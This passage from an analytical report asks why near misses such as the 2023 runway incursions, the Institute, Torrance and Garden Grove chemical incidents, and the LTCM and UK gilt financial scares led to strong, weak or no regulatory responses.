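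Congress has moved much more slowly than the FAA did. In July 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act, which would require military and civilian aircraft to use ADS-B more widely. The Senate passed it unanimously in December. The Pentagon supported the bill, then withdrew its support just before the House voted, citing cost and security. According to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill in February 2026, one vote short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required.

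In April the House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 to 10. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the victims' families objected because the bill relied on technology that was not ready to install. By July the NTSB was urging the two chambers to settle their differences (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

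On 17 November 2026 Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reports that there was no bill text yet. Cruz hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. Nearly 22 months after 67 people died, there was still no statute, despite organised families and a ready proposal, largely because one powerful department objected to its share of the cost.

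### The runway near-collisions of early 2023

In January and February 2023, several airliners nearly collided on American runways. At New York's Kennedy airport, an American Airlines jet crossed a runway without permission while a Delta jet was accelerating along it, and the Delta crew braked in time. At Austin, Texas, a FedEx cargo aircraft about to land in fog came within about 200 feet of a Southwest jet taking off from the same runway. At Boston, a private jet took off without clearance across the path of a landing JetBlue flight. The public rarely learns of a near miss quickly, but these incidents received national coverage even though nobody was hurt, helped by flight-tracking websites and recordings of the radio traffic that journalists could use within hours.

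| Response | Date | Rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| National news coverage and congressional hearings | 2023 | Attention |
| FAA safety summit with airlines, unions and airports | March 2023 | Attention; the summit bound nobody |
| NTSB investigations, and an independent review of the FAA | 2023 to 2024 | Inquiry |
| Safety alert urging airlines to check their procedures | March 2023 | Agency guidance |
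| More than $100 million for safer runway and taxiway layouts | 2023 | None; spending, not a rule |
| New displays that show tower controllers where aircraft are on the ground | From 2024 | None; the FAA installed its own equipment |
| Provisions in the FAA Reauthorization Act | May 2024 | Statute |

The Act required the FAA to put runway-monitoring technology in more airports and to hire as many controllers as it could train. It also required cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. In both the Kennedy and Austin cases, new audio had overwritten the crews' conversations before investigators could retrieve them. The NTSB had been asking for longer recordings since 2018, so Congress already had a finished proposal.

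Congress passed an aviation law about 16 months after near misses that hurt nobody, sooner than after the Washington collision. But Congress has to renew the FAA's authority every few years, and the previous authority had been due to expire in September 2023, so it would have passed a large aviation law anyway. The near misses influenced some of its contents. The ROTOR Act had no such deadline to help it pass. A group that wants a rule after a near miss probably has a much better chance if a renewal is already due.

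The same Act shows how limited that influence was. On 18 April 2024, a Southwest jet was crossing a runway at Reagan National as a JetBlue flight began its take-off on the same runway, and both crews stopped. The senators from Virginia and Maryland cited the event in opposing a plan to add five daily return flights to the airport. Four weeks later, Congress passed the Act with the added flights included.

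### Safer without new rules?

Defenders of the current system can argue that counting laws and regulations leaves out most of the effects of near misses. Airlines rewrite procedures, retrain crews and buy equipment without waiting for an order, and when a fix works, there is no crash to investigate. There is evidence for this. The airline in the 1974 near miss warned its crews. At Reagan National, one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering avoidance alerts in airliners. Some airlines have already fitted ADS-B In to newer aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). The FAA also counted fewer serious runway incursions in 2024 than in 2023, though part of that fall may be chance.

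In these examples, unlike the refused proposals, each organisation learned of a danger in its own operations and could fix it without much expense or disruption. To move Route 4, the people who saw the danger had to persuade managers elsewhere, and the change would have affected the Army, the police and the airlines. The argument therefore holds fairly well for training and cockpit procedures, but much less well for crowded airspace, where making flying safer can mean allowing fewer flights.

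After the collision at Reagan National, the FAA used data it already held to review helicopter routes at other airports and found hazards that it decided needed action. Voluntary learning had not dealt with those hazards either. This suggests that Reagan National was not an exceptional failure, although investigators examined its records so closely only because of the crash.

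## When has a chemical accident without deaths led to new law?

On 11 August 1985, a toxic cloud escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Institute, West Virginia, and drifted into a residential area. About 135 people went to hospital, and nobody died. Fourteen months later, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act required American companies to disclose the dangerous chemicals they kept. The law may not have been a response to the leak alone, because gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed at least 2,000 people eight months before the leak.

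### The leak at Institute

The Institute plant was the only US plant that made methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed people at Bhopal. After that disaster, Union Carbide spent about $5 million on safety there and declared that nothing similar could happen at Institute. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the improvements had focused on the methyl isocyanate unit. The August leak came from another unit, where steam had overheated a vessel containing aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient.

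The warning to neighbours was slow, as Coppock describes in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*. The shift supervisor didn't know what had escaped, so he ran a computer model for methyl isocyanate, which predicted that the cloud would stay on the site. The county learned of the release after eleven minutes and sounded its siren about half an hour after the leak began. The plant's doctor told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant, although a year earlier the company had put it in its most toxic category in a memorandum to a congressional subcommittee.

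By one o'clock that afternoon, the three national television networks had contacted the company. At least 69 articles appeared in the first week. Senator Robert Byrd and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) toured the plant, and about 350 people attended a meeting sponsored by a local group, People Concerned About MIC (methyl isocyanate).

Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, promised that the company would sound the alarm first and apologise later if it was unnecessary. But he also played down the accident to investors. He told securities analysts that "Nobody's ever been killed in the Kanawha Valley" by the company's products, the Los Angeles Times reported, and complained that residents had not come to its emergency drills. The federal workplace safety agency settled the case for a $4,400 fine and a $25,000 training simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times'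 *The Nation* (1986).

### Did Bhopal or Institute produce the law?

Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, wrote that both houses of Congress had passed right-to-know provisions "in the wake of" the leak and the Bhopal disaster, but concluded that Bhopal was the main trigger.

The dates support him. The EPA announced a voluntary programme to help communities plan for chemical emergencies in June 1985. On 25 June a House subcommittee approved a bill that included a community right-to-know provision. Both steps came more than six weeks before the leak at Institute.

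Legislators also had models to copy. States had begun passing laws in the late 1970s that let workers know which chemicals they handled, and by 1986 about 23 states had extended the idea to people living near plants. Congress put the national provisions in a bill to renew Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Superfund's taxes had expired in 1985, so Congress had a strong reason to pass the bill, as it did with the aviation law of 2024.

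The leak at Institute could have mattered most on 10 December 1985, when the House voted 212 to 211 to make companies report their emissions of cancer-causing and other very hazardous chemicals. Memory of the leak could have decided so close a vote, but so could almost anything else. In *Superfund*, the League of Conservation Voters, which scores legislators on environmental votes, based its case for the amendment on the "public outcry" over Bhopal.

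The Institute leak weakened one argument against legislation, that Bhopal was a foreign accident that American standards would have prevented. It also showed why companies should have to report a release at once, which the Act requires. Congress would probably have passed a right-to-know law even without the leak, which, had Bhopal not happened, would probably have led to the small fine, some changes at the company and an angry local campaign.

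Even fatal accidents in the United States had not led to a national law on chemical emergencies. Montgomery cites an EPA database of 6,928 sudden releases of toxic chemicals, chosen for their potential to cause large-scale harm, in which 138 people had died. Bhopal was a much larger disaster, and because an American company was involved, people could imagine the same thing happening near them.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, Title III of the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986, required disclosure and emergency planning. It did not require companies to prevent accidents; at the time, only New Jersey did, for plants handling the most hazardous substances. In 1990, a year after an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, Congress gave the EPA power to require prevention. The same law created the Chemical Safety Board,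 which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules or fines.

### Richmond's five years

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of hydrocarbon vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 escaped. Smoke spread over nearby towns, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Hospitals admitted about twenty of them.

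The Chemical Safety Board found that sulphur compounds in the oil had thinned the pipe until it burst. Chevron's own specialists had repeatedly recommended inspecting or replacing such pipes, but managers had not acted on the advice effectively. The Board also criticised the regulatory system, in which regulators mostly checked whether a company had followed the required procedures and did not make it keep reducing its risks.

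California's workplace safety agency fined Chevron nearly $1 million in January 2013. Later that year the state passed a law, which building unions had wanted, requiring refineries to use contractors with trained workers. The state did not adopt the broader refinery-safety rule until May 2017, and it took effect that October. The rule requires refiners to look for the most effective protection they can feasibly use, to study how each process could damage its equipment, and to let workers stop unsafe operations.

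The delay was partly due to the breadth of the remedy. Governor Jerry Brown set up a group of state agencies to review refinery safety as a whole, and it reported in February 2014. A rule that only required refineries to inspect similar pipes could have been much shorter. The Chemical Safety Board's staff wanted California to go further by adopting a "safety case" system, in which a company must convince the regulator that its plant is safe before running it. Two of the Board's three members voted in January 2014 to postpone that recommendation. California used some of the system's ideas but did not adopt it.

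The state then had to draft the rule, negotiate with refiners, unions and neighbours, and estimate the cost. RAND, a research organisation that the state hired, put the cost at about $58 million a year. By the time formal rulemaking began in July 2016, the Torrance refinery had exploded. RAND estimated in its analysis that Californian drivers had paid about $2.4 billion extra for petrol because the accident reduced supply. This strengthened the economic case for the rule, which an earlier accident had prompted.

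Washington State took longer than California's five years to adopt a new refinery rule, even though its accident was fatal. An explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes killed seven workers in April 2010, and the state did not adopt the rule until December 2023. However, California had an active governor, and Contra Costa County, which includes Richmond, had had its own industrial safety ordinance since the late 1990s.

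### The acid at Torrance and Philadelphia

Some refineries use hydrogen fluoride to make a high-octane ingredient of petrol. If the hydrogen fluoride escapes, it can form a toxic cloud that stays near the ground and travels for miles. Many other refineries use sulphuric acid instead, which does not spread this way, but they need much more of it.

On 18 February 2015, hydrocarbons leaked into a pollution-control unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, and exploded. Four workers had minor injuries. According to the Chemical Safety Board, a piece of debris of about 40 tons landed within about five feet of a tank holding tens of thousands of pounds of hydrogen fluoride mixed with an additive meant to limit its spread. The Board called the event a serious near miss and found that the refinery had relied on an outdated procedure and on equipment that could not reliably keep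 hydrocarbons out of the unit. ExxonMobil withheld some records about the acid, and the government went to court to get them.

Residents formed the Torrance Refinery Action Alliance to get rid of hydrogen fluoride. The regional air-quality regulator considered a rule to phase it out at Torrance and at Valero's refinery in nearby Wilmington, the only two refineries in California that used it. The refiners said that replacing it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many refinery workers feared for their jobs. In September 2019 the regulator dropped the proposed ban and accepted the companies' voluntary commitments to improve their defences, such as barriers and water sprays.

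The decision came less than three months after an accident in which the acid did escape. On 21 June 2019, a corroded pipe elbow failed in the hydrogen fluoride unit at Philadelphia Energy Solutions, a large refinery in the middle of the city. The vapour ignited, and explosions threw a 19-ton piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. The Chemical Safety Board estimated that about 5,200 pounds of hydrogen fluoride escaped and that water sprays caught more than a third of it. Within about a minute, a control-room operator had started draining the rest of the acid, roughly 339,000 pounds, into an emergency tank. Only a few workers were hurt, none seriously.

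The elbow contained more nickel and copper than current standards recommend, so it had corroded faster than the pipes around it, and nobody had inspected it. In its 2022 report, the Board recommended that the EPA require refineries to consider safer alternatives to hydrogen fluoride and review the chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The local argument had already ended by then, because the company had announced the refinery's closure within days of the fire and filed for bankruptcy a month later, and the site's next owner planned warehouses.

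An engineer could read Philadelphia as evidence that the safeguards worked, because the operator and the drainage system kept most of the acid from the fire. At Torrance, only the path of the debris kept the tank from a direct hit. Torrance was probably the better argument for a ban, but the danger there was much harder for the public to see. Photographs of Philadelphia showed a fireball, while campaigners at Torrance had to explain what would have happened if a piece of metal had landed five feet from where it did.

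### A federal rule that keeps changing

The EPA's accident-prevention rule covers about 12,000 American facilities that use very hazardous substances. Attempts to strengthen it began after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in April 2013. President Obama ordered a review that August, and a stronger rule followed in January 2017. The next administration paused key provisions, and the EPA repealed several of them in December 2019, despite the Philadelphia explosion six months earlier.

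The EPA restored many of the requirements in March 2024. The new rule requires independent audits after accidents, gives workers a larger role in safety decisions, and makes certain plants consider safer technology. It specifically includes refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, probably the clearest effect of the near misses on federal policy. These refineries would have to study alternatives but could keep using the acid. A group of states and industry bodies challenged the rule in court.

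On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed cutting the rule back again. *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) reports that existing plants would no longer have to do the safer-technology analysis. The proposal would also reverse or weaken duties on audits, employee participation and public information, according to *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the change at the proposed-rule stage. The 2024 rule remains law until the EPA finishes a new one, but companies have until May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 rule's new prevention duties.

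The EPA expects its proposal to save companies about $240 million a year. It argues that some requirements duplicate workplace safety rules and that others lack specific data showing they reduce accidents. Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, opposes the change for the Union of Concerned Scientists and compares the rule's history to a never-ending game of ping pong.

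The agency's point about duplication is reasonable where two regulators ask for the same paperwork. Its demand for data is harder to meet, because nobody can measure the effect of duties that have not yet taken effect. California's refinery rule might provide some evidence, but serious accidents are rare even there. The demand is especially hard to meet after a near miss, because the disaster the rule should prevent has never happened.

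### Garden Grove's four months

A more recent accident produced a state law much faster. On 21 May 2026, a tank holding about 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate, a chemical used to make plastics, began to overheat at the GKN Aerospace factory in Garden Grove, California. Straight Arrow News' *‘Catastrophic’ explosion averted, but thousands in California remain evacuated* attributes the overheating to a faulty valve in the tank's refrigeration system. Officials told about 50,000 people to leave their homes. The temperature gauge had reached its maximum of 100 degrees Fahrenheit, so for a time the crews did not know how hot the chemical was. They found a crack that had relieved some of the pressure. By 25 May the tank was cooling, and they judged that the worst kind of explosion was no longer possible.

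Senator Tom Umberg, who represents the area, later said there had been no explosion and no reported injuries. Giraldo, Romine and colleagues (2026) reported in *Threat of catastrophic vapor blast is gone, but other dangers loom* that some residents described symptoms of exposure, although monitors found no leak.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Tom Umberg's chemical safety bill on 27 September, four months after the Garden Grove evacuation. According to Umberg's *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Umberg’s Chemical Safety Legislation Following Garden Grove Emergency*, new sites that store reactive chemicals and could explode must have backup cooling or another approved safeguard, and cannot be next to homes. Existing sites will be inspected at least every three years. Companies that store large amounts of methyl methacrylate must also plan to prevent accidents under the state's existing programme.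 Umberg argued that California could not rely on luck to protect people, but that reading of the event is open to challenge.

Nine days earlier, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on where factories could go, which would have narrowed the state's 2025 exemption from environmental review for advanced manufacturing. Its sponsor, Senator Catherine Blakespear, cited Garden Grove. Business groups opposed the bill, and Newsom said its requirements would make the exemption impractical for many projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom rejects effort to roll back CEQA exemptions for advanced manufacturing* (2026). The near miss led to a rule on a particular hazard, mostly at future sites, but not to the reversal of a recent policy that industry valued.

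California also took longer to pass a law after an accident that killed people. An explosion at a fireworks facility in Esparto killed seven on 1 July 2025, and KPBS's *Gov. Newsom signs Esparto-inspired fireworks bill aiming to close state loopholes* (2026) reports that Newsom signed the resulting law almost fifteen months later, the same weekend as Umberg's. The legislative calendar explains part of the difference. The sponsor introduced the Esparto bill in September 2025, as that year's session was ending, while the Garden Grove accident happened with three months of the 2026 session left.

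### Comparing the accidents

The table sets Garden Grove beside the four older cases. The entries on visibility and campaigns are judgements.

| | Institute, 1985 | Richmond, 2012 | Torrance, 2015 | Philadelphia, 2019 | Garden Grove, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger | Toxic cloud; about 135 people in hospital | Smoke; about 15,000 sought treatment | Explosion visible, danger from the acid hidden | Large explosions; acid release invisible | No explosion, but about 50,000 told to leave |
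| Recent disaster for comparison | Bhopal, same company | Anacortes, a refinery in another state | Richmond, without deaths | Torrance, a near miss | Esparto, a different hazard |
| Local campaign | Strong | Strong | Strong, against one chemical | Strong, but the refinery closed | Strong pressure from residents and their senator |
| Remedy or substitute | Disclosure laws in many states | Better pipe materials and inspection | Sulphuric acid, at high cost | The same | Backup cooling, inspections |
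| Who acted | Congress | State agencies | Regional regulator | EPA, in part | State legislature |
| Strongest response | Statute in 14 months | Binding rule in about 5 years | Voluntary commitments in 4½ years | Federal rule in 2024, now at risk | Statute in 4 months |

Public visibility helped the case for new law after the accidents at Institute, Richmond and Garden Grove, where thousands of people were ill, frightened or away from home. It helped less in Philadelphia, where the explosion was spectacular but the refinery's closure removed the immediate danger to the neighbourhood. At Torrance, a local campaign was not enough to produce a new law.

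The availability of a proven substitute, sulphuric acid, did not lead to a ban on hydrogen fluoride either. Two refiners would have had to pay for expensive new units, and their workers feared closure. The successful laws required cheaper changes or spread the cost over many firms. Garden Grove's strictest requirements apply to facilities that have not been built yet, so there are fewer owners to oppose them.

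A recent disaster mattered most at Institute, because it had killed thousands and involved the same company and a plant making the same gas. Garden Grove shows that a state can pass a law without such a close comparison. But states can act on a local hazard without persuading legislators from places that have never faced it, and California could add one more chemical to its existing accident-prevention programme. It is too soon to know how strictly officials will enforce the new law.

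## Why did near-collapses in finance lead to little new regulation?

In finance, a near miss is a failure that could have spread through the system but that somebody stopped before the public lost money. The failing firm's owners may still lose nearly everything. The best-known American case is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an investment fund whose creditors rescued it in September 1998, days before it would probably have defaulted. Regulators agreed that the danger had been serious, but two years later Congress exempted from most regulation the kind of private contract that made up the majority of the fund's derivatives.

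### A fund that borrowed too much

LTCM was a hedge fund, a private investment pool that serves wealthy people and institutions and can avoid most of the rules on public funds. It looked for related prices that had moved unusually far apart. For example, if the interest rate on company bonds rose well above the rate on government bonds, it bought company bonds and sold borrowed government bonds, and it made money if the gap narrowed. It relied on spreading such bets across many markets, as McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained to a House committee.

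The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management returned about 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but it did not shrink its bets. By 31 August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. These figures come from *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators.

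The fund had lost $1.8 billion in August alone and had only $2.3 billion of its own money left. Its assets were about 54 times that amount, compared with about 26 times its January capital, so a net loss of less than 2 per cent on them would have wiped it out.

LTCM also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Their face value was about $1.4 trillion, made up of more than $500 billion on futures exchanges, more than $750 billion in swaps and over $150 billion in options and other private contracts. Face value greatly overstates what a firm can lose. Two firms that swap interest payments on $100 million never hand over the $100 million, only the difference between the payments. Even so, LTCM's positions were too large to sell quickly without moving prices against itself.

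On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere moved into the safest assets, so the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened in many markets at once. Its bets were spread across countries, but nearly all of them depended on such gaps narrowing.

### The rescue

By 21 September the fund was so short of cash that it could have defaulted within two days. The New York Fed invited the fund's main creditors to meet, and on 23 September fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund, leaving the original owners with 10 per cent. The Fed hosted the talks and urged the firms to find a solution, but it provided no public money.

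McDonough testified that losses to the creditors would not have been enough reason for the Fed to get involved. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest counterparties (the firms on the other side of its contracts) could lose $3 billion to $5 billion in total. He was more worried that more than 75 firms would rush to replace their contracts with LTCM, which could have moved prices so sharply that some markets stopped working for a day or longer. Investors with no connection to the fund would then have lost money, and American companies would have paid more to borrow.

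It is hard to say how close this came to happening. McDonough conceded that his judgement might have been different without the turmoil of August, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted that economists disagreed about whether systemic risk existed at all. The fund also had an alternative to the creditors' rescue. On the morning of 23 September another group of investors offered to buy its portfolio, and the creditors suspended their talks until the offer lapsed at half past twelve. Nobody else had come forward by then, though a critic of the Fed could say that a private buyer would have appeared anyway.

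### From a warning to an exemption

In April 1999 the Working Group reported that market discipline, the limits that lenders impose on borrowers to protect themselves, had "largely broken down" in LTCM's case. Banks and brokers had settled for little information from the fund because they admired its partners and wanted its business. The group made eight recommendations, including more disclosure by hedge funds, better risk management by their lenders, and more power for regulators to get information about brokers' unregulated affiliates. It considered regulating hedge funds directly but did not recommend this, because of the cost and because funds might move abroad.

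Most of the response to the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management consisted of guidance and voluntary commitments. Bank regulators told examiners to look harder at lending to hedge funds, and twelve large banks and securities firms set up a group to write better standards. Congress did not pass a hedge fund disclosure law. In 2005 it did make it easier for creditors to close out contracts with a bankrupt firm, but it had first received that proposal six months before the rescue.

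A separate dispute about derivatives had begun before LTCM got into trouble. On 7 May 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, asked for comments on whether its exemptions for private derivatives were still suitable (CFTC, 1998). It asked about capital, reporting and record-keeping, among other things, but proposed no rule. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts that the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a joint statement the same day expressing "grave concerns". The Treasury then drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. The CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, asked senators to consider the bill very carefully.

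The rescue did not change these positions. On 1 October, eight days later, Born called LTCM a "wakeup call" in testimony for the CFTC, but that same week congressional negotiators had attached a ban on new CFTC swap rules to an agricultural spending bill. The ban lasted until 30 March 1999. On 30 September the chairmen of the two agriculture committees had asked the Working Group to study private derivatives. One of them later told a U.S. Senate hearing that the request came after both the near-collapse and signs that the CFTC might regulate the contracts on its own. He wanted to bring "certainty" to the market.

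Born left the CFTC in 1999. That November, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included her successor, unanimously advised Congress to exclude most private derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforced. The group's report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), is mainly concerned with legal certainty. If a court decided that a swap was really a futures contract, the party losing money on it might be able to avoid paying because the swap had not been traded on an exchange. Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, and passed the act in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. Deadlines for must-pass bills had helped safety advocates in aviation and chemicals,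 but here they helped opponents of regulation.

### Why the warning had so little effect

The rescue's success probably weakened the case for new law, because there was no default, frozen market or cost to taxpayers to anger constituents. Lenders also became less cautious, and the Working Group found them easing their terms for hedge funds again by April 1999. But policymakers knew about the danger. The Fed described it to Congress within eight days of the rescue, and Greenspan, its chairman, signed the Working Group's April report.

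Another explanation is opposition from the industry. According to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by the consumer campaign group Public Citizen, the Treasury official Lawrence Summers reportedly telephoned Born in early 1998 and said that thirteen bankers in his office expected her plan to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reports that bankers and other regulators feared the business would move overseas. Dealers had a real interest in legal certainty as well as in avoiding costs, and they had a proposal ready before anyone proposed a rule to limit the borrowing.

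Officials also believed that lenders would limit the risk from hedge funds, and they kept this belief after lenders failed to restrain Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, told the House committee that lenders' self-interest had controlled this risk "with few exceptions", of which LTCM was one. He saw lenders as the first line of defence and bank examiners as the second. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (October 1999) reported that regulators had thought until the near-collapse that creditors were restraining the funds.

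This third explanation seems to fit the regulators best, because it accounts for both their opposition in May and their advice after the rescue. Industry pressure better explains how quickly Congress passed the ban. The quiet ending mattered mainly because it gave outsiders no reason to overrule this small policy community.

Greenspan had a reasonable case for reading the near miss as a sign of resilience. He thought it remarkable how few such cases there had been in the previous five years. The owners of Long-Term Capital Management lost most of their money. The firms that had lent to it too freely paid for the rescue, later recovered their investment and closed the fund. He accepted that softening private losses could encourage others to take more risk, but thought a panic sale would have hurt innocent investors.

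The defence's weak point is that the rescue depended on a few large firms being healthy enough to pay. In September 2008 the New York Fed again called Wall Street's leading bankers together, this time to try to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The bankers were worried about their own firms, no buyer completed a deal, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

### The gilt crisis of 2022

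British regulators did more after a near miss in the market for gilts (UK government bonds). Many employers' pension schemes owe fixed payments decades ahead, and the estimated cost of those payments rises when long-term interest rates fall. They protected themselves by buying long-dated gilts, which gain value when rates fall. To keep money free for other investments, many bought the gilts through funds that used borrowed money.

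As a simplified example, suppose a fund buys £100 of long-dated gilts with £30 of its own money and £70 of borrowed money. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose roughly £20 in value, leaving the fund with £10 of its own. Lenders then demand more collateral. If the pension schemes cannot send cash in time, the fund must sell gilts, which pushes prices down and rates up and leads lenders to demand still more collateral.

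On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on thirty-year gilts rose from under 4 per cent to about 5 per cent in less than a week. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts. It had bought about £19 billion by 14 October, which gave pension schemes time to find cash. It later sold the gilts at a profit.

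In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks across the whole financial system, recommended that these funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of about 2.5 percentage points. In the example, the fund would need about £50 of its own money for each £100 of gilts. The Pensions Regulator included the figure in its guidance for pension schemes. Most of the pooled funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, whose regulators imposed a binding minimum of 3 points in April 2024.

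| | LTCM, 1998 | UK gilt crisis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the failure | Private creditors, at the Fed's invitation | The central bank, with public money at risk |
| Who could impose a remedy | Several regulators who disagreed; Congress for most new powers | Existing regulators, without new law |
| Remedy proposed | Many measures for many kinds of firm | One minimum buffer for one kind of fund |
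| Regulators abroad | Officials feared funds would move there | Ireland and Luxembourg cooperated |
| Strongest response | Guidance, then a statute exempting most private derivatives | Binding rule abroad, guidance in the UK |

Public money must have mattered, since the Bank could hardly promise billions and then leave the funds free to need the money again. The remedy was also cheap by then, because higher interest rates had reduced the schemes' estimated liabilities and many needed less borrowing anyway. British officials had also lived through 2008, and few would still have argued that lenders alone could be trusted to limit borrowing. The two cases cannot show how much each difference contributed.

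The British response was still narrow, and it came after a real emergency. In 2018 the committee had looked at the same funds' need for cash and asked for closer monitoring rather than larger buffers.

### Would acting in 1998 have softened 2008?

Stanford Magazine's profile of Born, *Prophet and Loss*, reports that some people think the 2008 crisis could have been "averted or muted" if officials had listened to her. In an interview reproduced by Better Markets, which campaigns for financial regulation, LTCM's former general counsel said that the United States had seen near-catastrophe and "decided to double-down".

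Born's argument was strongest on derivatives. Born (1998) pointed out in *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.* that traders on futures exchanges had to post initial margin, a deposit against future losses, but LTCM had reportedly refused to post any with its swap counterparties. Ten years later, the insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt without initial margin. When mortgage securities lost value, AIG could not meet its counterparties' demands for collateral, and the Fed lent it $85 billion. A margin rule would have made those sales more expensive from the start, and a reporting rule would have shown regulators how much AIG had sold.

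But no one had even drafted such a rule. Credit default swaps were a small market in 1998, and an insurer trading through London might have escaped an American rule. Reporting alone also has limits. The CFTC received daily reports of LTCM's exchange-traded futures, yet it learned of the fund's trouble from the Treasury on the day of the rescue.

The near miss also exposed how much investment banks borrowed, though this got less attention at the time than hedge funds did. GAO calculated that Lehman's assets were 28 times its capital in 1998, the same ratio as LTCM's at the end of 1997, and that Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch had higher ratios. The SEC responded that these firms held less volatile assets. GAO suggested that Congress consider letting regulators examine the firms' unregulated affiliates and set capital standards for them. The Working Group listed a similar idea only as a possible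 later step. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary program to supervise the largest investment banks as whole groups. The SEC's chairman ended it in September 2008, admitting that voluntary regulation did not work. A binding limit on the banks' borrowing would probably have helped most.

Other causes of the 2008 crisis had little to do with LTCM. The losses began with American mortgages that lenders had made carelessly, packaged into securities and sold with high credit ratings. Hedge funds, the main subject of the 1998 hearings, were not central to the crisis, so the disclosure law that Congress failed to pass would have made little difference.

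The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, rejected the idea that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the crisis, and its majority called the 2000 act a key turning point. Four of its ten members dissented, one of them mainly blaming government housing policy. There is better evidence that stricter regulation would have made the crisis milder than that it would have prevented it. Tighter rules on margin and on investment banks' borrowing would probably have left AIG and Lehman less exposed when house prices fell, but house prices would still have fallen.

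## Which features let an event without deaths change policy?

In 1998 American officials saw how close Long-Term Capital Management had come to disrupting the markets, but two years later Congress exempted most private derivatives from regulation. In 2022 British officials stopped a dangerous spiral in the gilt market, and regulators then limited borrowing by the funds behind it. Researchers who study risk and disasters variously attribute such differences to what an event suggests about the future, how news of it spreads, how much harm people can see, who is pressing for a remedy, or whether a regulator can act without a new law.

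### What an accident signals

Some risk analysts used to estimate the social cost of an accident from the number of people it killed. A common formula was N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α sets how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. If α is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people has a cost of 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a total cost of 100. If N is zero, the cost is zero whatever the value of α, so the formula gives Three Mile Island a social cost of zero.

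In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected all formulas that estimate an accident's effect on society from the number of deaths. They argued that the number is a poor guide because people also treat an accident as a sign of future trouble. An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes further accidents seem more likely or more serious. An event's signal value is how strongly it suggests this.

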